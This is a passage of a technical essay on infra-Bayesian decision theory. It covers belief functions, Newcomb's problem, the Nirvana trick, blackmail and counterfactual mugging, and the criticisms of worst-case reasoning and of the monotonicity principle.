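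The agent can convert between the two kinds of hypothesis. To get a belief function from a hypothesis about the world, it performs the 1-update on each policy. To go back, it pools the sets for all the policies and stays completely uncertain about which one it will follow. A hypothesis about the world corresponds exactly to a belief function only if converting it and then converting back leaves it unchanged. Such a hypothesis describes what would happen under each policy but includes no prediction of which one the agent will choose.

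This gives a test for the earlier encodings. The author applies it here by giving every outcome a utility of 0. The single forecast, 0.999L + 0.001RC, then has a lower expectation of 0. Updating it on each path gives guaranteed utilities of 0.001 and 0.999, so the lower expectation after the round trip is 0.001. The hypothesis has changed, so this encoding fails. The encoding for random rays fails in the same way if the agent updates on its movement, but passes if the outcomes record its decision. The set {L, RC} passes without changes.

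The test also passes a hypothesis on which the agent is certain not to launch missiles, even though the resulting belief function assigns a contradiction, with value 1, to launching. The modeller still has to supply a non-contradictory answer for every policy.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

Belief functions fall into three kinds according to how the agent's policy may affect what happens. Each kind includes the one before it.

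In a **causal** belief function, the agent affects what happens only through its acts. The world is an environment, a fixed rule that turns acts into observations, and the agent is uncertain which environment it is in. The fork with random rays is an example, since the chance that the ray strikes doesn't depend on what the agent outputs.

The basic object here is a belief function rather than a set of environments, because such sets can differ in ways that no agent could detect. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and a light shows red or green with equal chances, whichever button it presses. One can describe this as an even mixture of "always red" and "always green", or as an even mixture of "the first button gives red and the second green" and the reverse. Both descriptions give the same belief function.

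In a **pseudocausal** belief function, the world follows a destiny, a complete history that already includes the agent's acts. The agent's policy matters because it makes some destinies impossible. Formally, for any two policies π and π′ and any utility function, the 1-update of Θ(π) on the histories that π′ could have produced must be worth at least as much as Θ(π′). This means that an agent that follows π′ in a world set up for π must do at least as well as it would in a world set up for π′, if histories that contradict π′ count as utility 1. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box meets this condition.

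An **acausal** belief function is any belief function. What happens may depend on the policy itself, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is acausal but fits neither of the narrower kinds, because the predictor may leave out the million based on what the agent would do on seeing it, in which case the agent never sees it.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

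The belief function for the fork agreed with CDT, which might suggest that the infra-Bayesian approach is CDT with extra machinery. Newcomb's problem shows otherwise. With a perfect predictor, the natural encoding is the set {one box and full, two boxes and empty}. If $1,001,000 counts as a utility of 1, the 1-update gives:

| Updating on | From "one box and full" | From "two boxes and empty" | Lower expectation |
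|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Taking both boxes | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The agent takes only the opaque box, like an evidential agent and unlike a causal one. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, each policy gets its own distribution over whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

This encoding has the same form as {L, RC}, in which going right brings the ray. Both sets pair each act with one fixed circumstance, and the update treats that circumstance as something the agent selects by acting. So the reasoning that leads the agent to take one box also leads it to go left when rays accompany every right turn. Anyone who accepts one result and rejects the other needs a reason for encoding the two stories differently.

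A causal theorist has such a reason in Newcomb's problem, and the formalism can express it. If the contents of the box are independent of the choice, the set should also include "one box and empty" and "two boxes and full". The lower expectation of taking one box then falls to 0, while the lower expectation of taking both stays at 0.001, so the agent takes both.

The table also illustrates the Nirvana trick, an older device for describing predictors. Suppose the modeller wants to use only environments that respond to acts, with no access to the agent's policy. The modeller writes one environment for each possible prediction and adds an imaginary state, Nirvana, with the highest possible reward. If the agent ever does something other than what the environment predicted, it enters Nirvana and stays there. The payoffs are then:

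| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 |

The agent judges each row by its worst entry. Nirvana is never the worst, so the agent in effect considers only accurate predictions. Nirvana does the same job as the contradiction ⊥ in the 1-update, which also has maximum utility and appears whenever an act conflicts with a destiny. The trick is therefore less arbitrary than it may look, even though nobody thinks that surprising a predictor leads to paradise. Replacing ⊥ with a state called Nirvana turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one and leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The opposite trick also works in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that judged each policy by its best case would ignore false predictions if they carried an infinite penalty.

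*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies this idea to an agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Each state of the model records the policy that the predictor expects, and any act that departs from that policy leads to a contradiction with zero expected loss. A learning agent that includes this model among its hypotheses must learn to take one box to guarantee low regret, the gap between its result and the best result available.

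### Blackmail

The termite letter tests the approach from the other side, because here EDT gives the advice that most people reject. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* sets the chance of termites at 1% and lets the policy determine when the letter arrives:

| Policy | Letter arrives | No letter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 99%: no termites, loses $1,000 | 1%: termites, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
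| Refuse | 1%: termites, loses $1,000,000 | 99%: no termites, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay. Termites are equally likely whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, and a policy of paying only ensures that the letter comes when the house is sound. An evidential agent pays because, once it has the letter, it no longer considers the cases in which no letter comes.

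Under the worst-case rule, the agent also considers false predictions, but these do not change the result. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a payer to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and paying then produces a contradiction, so the expected loss is 0. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, the letter comes only when there are no termites, and refusing then produces a contradiction. The remaining loss comes from the 1% chance of termites without a letter, so the expected loss is $10,000, as before.

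When the letter arrives, the infra-Bayesian agent sticks to its policy because its update still includes the 99% of cases in which an agent that refuses gets no letter.

However, this holds only if the agent started from a hypothesis that includes those cases. If a modeller instead begins the story after the letter has arrived and writes {pays and no termites, refuses and termites}, the set has the same form as the one for Newcomb's problem, and the agent pays. The formal theory does not determine how far back the modeller should begin.

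### Mistakes that never come to light

The worst-case rule removes false predictions only if the agent has some chance of showing that they are false. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, it may have no such chance. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 if it sees the million and take both boxes if it doesn't. If the predictor is right about this agent, the agent gets $1,000,000. But if the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes on seeing the million, the box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000, and nothing it does conflicts with the prediction. This is the worst case, so the agent values the policy at $1,000. It puts the same value on always taking both boxes, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn the million.

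This changes if the predictor mistakenly fills the box, or mistakenly leaves it empty, 1% of the time. An agent whose policy the predictor has misjudged then sees the million once in a hundred times, leaves the $1,000, and contradicts the prediction. If Nirvana is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it rules out the false prediction.

With a finite maximum, the size of the maximum matters. The next figures are the author's own. Let a contradiction be worth N dollars. The good policy is worth

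0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $1,000 = $990,010

if the prediction is accurate, and $990 + 0.01N if it is false. Always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. The agent therefore chooses the good policy once N exceeds the top prize of $1,001,000, but it values that policy correctly only if N is at least $98.9 million. Below that, it still treats the false prediction as the worst case.

In general, the chance of exposing a misprediction must likewise be large enough, relative to how much the misprediction changes what happens, to make up for the harm. Raising the value of a contradiction relaxes this condition and lets the theory handle more predictors, but it also gives the agent a stronger incentive to diagonalise, so a designer has to balance the two.

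Repetition also helps. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* ends with a theorem that the agent's average loss approaches the best possible over enough repetitions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also announces this result as the link between the infra-Bayesian optimum and the true one. The theorem assumes a form of pseudocausality in which a misprediction does no harm if the agent could never expose it, so every harmful misprediction has some chance of leading to a contradiction. In the 1% example, a sequence with 500 harmful mispredictions keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its weight, so it can add very little to the agent's expected loss. With a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, the condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

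### Whether this is EDT in disguise

A sceptic may say that the infra-Bayesian agent is just an evidential agent with zero credence in worlds where the predictor errs, and that Nirvana only hides this. Defenders of the theory concede this for Newcomb's problem, because an evidential agent certain of the predictor's accuracy gets exactly the same values.

They reply that the theories come apart elsewhere, and their main example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, as does a causal agent. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies:

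value of paying = 0.5 · (−$100) + 0.5 · $10,000 = $4,950

value of refusing = $0

and pays even after seeing heads, because its update preserves the value of the plan.

This is a real difference from ordinary EDT, but it comes from choosing a policy in advance, not from the worst-case rule. An evidential agent that chose its policy before the toss and kept to it would also compare $4,950 with $0. It would also refuse the blackmailer, because losing $10,000 is better than losing $10,990. Whenever a belief function gives a single distribution for each policy, the lower expectation is the evidential formula applied to policies, with the conditional probabilities taken as given.

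The objection is therefore largely right about the textbook problems, including the fork as this section has encoded it. An evidentialist who treats P(o | a) as basic, and evaluates decisions instead of movements, gets 0.4995 and 0.3996 without a-measures. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to get such conditional values from a hypothesis about the world without forecasting the agent's choice, and a way to act when a policy's consequences have no single distribution. Kosoy instead sees the contribution as joining imprecise probabilities, which decision theorists already used, to the theory of learning by trial and error, and applying the result to problems like Newcomb's.

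### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

People rarely plan around the worst thing that could happen, such as a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent that took the worst case over everything conceivable would find every act equally bad.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because they take the worst case only within each hypothesis, not across their prior. Suppose an agent can carry on working or spend the day saying tearful goodbyes, and a meteor may be about to hit. With illustrative utilities,

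| | Nothing unusual happens | The meteor hits |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on working | 0.6 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the meteor hypothesis has a prior weight of 5%, working is worth 0.57 and saying goodbye 0.385, so the agent works. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor will hit, working is worth 0 and saying goodbye 0.1, so it says goodbye. A hypothesis under which every act leads to the same result, however bad, lowers all the values equally and doesn't affect the choice.

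The reply succeeds, but it leaves the modeller to decide which uncertainties get a prior, and in the fork example that decision can change what the agent does. So far the chance of a ray has been exactly 0.001. Suppose instead the agent knows only that it is at most 10% on either path. The lower expectations are then 0.45 for right and 0.36 for left, so the agent still goes right. If the chance could be anything at all, both lower expectations are 0 and the agent has no preference. If the agent knows that the chance is 0.001 on the left but only that it is at most 30% on the right, the lower expectations are 0.3996 for left and 0.35 for right, so it goes left. An agent that knows more about the path it usually takes could therefore stay on it out of caution, even after escaping the evidential trap.

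Kosoy defends the worst-case rule by pointing to the guarantees it supports. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and those hypotheses are learnable, in the long run the agent gets at least the utility that hypothesis guarantees. An agent that assumed the best case would have no comparable guarantee.

How reassuring this is depends on the hypotheses. Suppose an agent bets repeatedly on coin tosses. If an adversary picks the coin's bias once, at the start, the agent can learn the bias and bet accordingly. If the adversary can change the bias before every toss, the agent can't use past tosses to predict the next one, so it can't guarantee doing better than chance even if it learns that this hypothesis is true.

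Another objection is that pessimism about the unknown is sometimes systematically wrong. Random disturbances usually damage a city or a human body, so an agent that expects the unknown to make things worse is often right. But a shower of meteorites would improve a minefield by setting off some of the mines. Where somebody has made things worse than chance would, an agent should welcome disruption, but the worst-case rule inclines it to expect more harm. One could instead assume that unknown forces push the world towards whatever random disturbance would produce, but the existing guarantees are for the rule that uses the minimum.

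### Weak guarantees and the monotonicity principle

The positive results cover a small part of what the theory is meant to do. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* reports known bounds on regret for decision processes in which each act leads to a credal set of distributions over next states instead of a single distribution. The learning algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak and the implementation by Aryal and colleagues, both from 2026, cover only narrow classes of problem. None of these results shows that an agent in a complex world could discover for itself whether cosmic rays cause its right turns or follow from them.

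The most serious criticism is that the monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism requires agents to act as if no event had negative value. Such an agent can prefer a happy life to an empty room, but it can't count creating a suffering person as worse than creating nobody. Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of the theory, in late 2021, and Kosoy discusses it in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022).

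Critics argue that the problem reaches beyond physicalism, given one further assumption about value. The assumption is that repeating exactly the same experience matters less each time, so that a thousand identical copies of a person in pain are less than a thousand times as bad as one. The argument then runs:

1. The agent assumes the worst about parts of the world it knows nothing about, such as the insides of subatomic particles.
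2. It therefore acts as if those parts already contained enormous numbers of copies of every kind of suffering.
3. One more copy adds almost nothing. If badness grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, then after a billion copies the next adds about a billionth of a unit.
4. The agent makes no such assumption about good experiences, because hidden happiness would make the world better. A new good experience keeps its full value.
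5. So the agent would create a person and torture him for a century if a child got an ice cream as a result.

An ordinary Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, so the same assumption about copies does not bias its choices the way it biases those of an agent that plans for the worst case.

One response is to reject the assumption about copies and hold that each repetition is as bad as the first, but physicalism relies on a strong form of that assumption, on which a second identical experience makes no difference. The other is to accept the conclusion and try to limit the damage. Kosoy regards the principle as a serious problem, though she has at times considered living with it, on the grounds that resources spent on suffering could have produced something good instead. That would make the agent reluctant to create suffering where it could create happiness,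 but it would not prevent suffering that takes few resources and helps the agent get something it wants.

Work has begun on a third option, a version of physicalism without the principle. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an online index of research on the theory, lists Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* for April 2025. The treatment of the two paths needs neither version, because no utility there is negative and nothing depends on counting copies.
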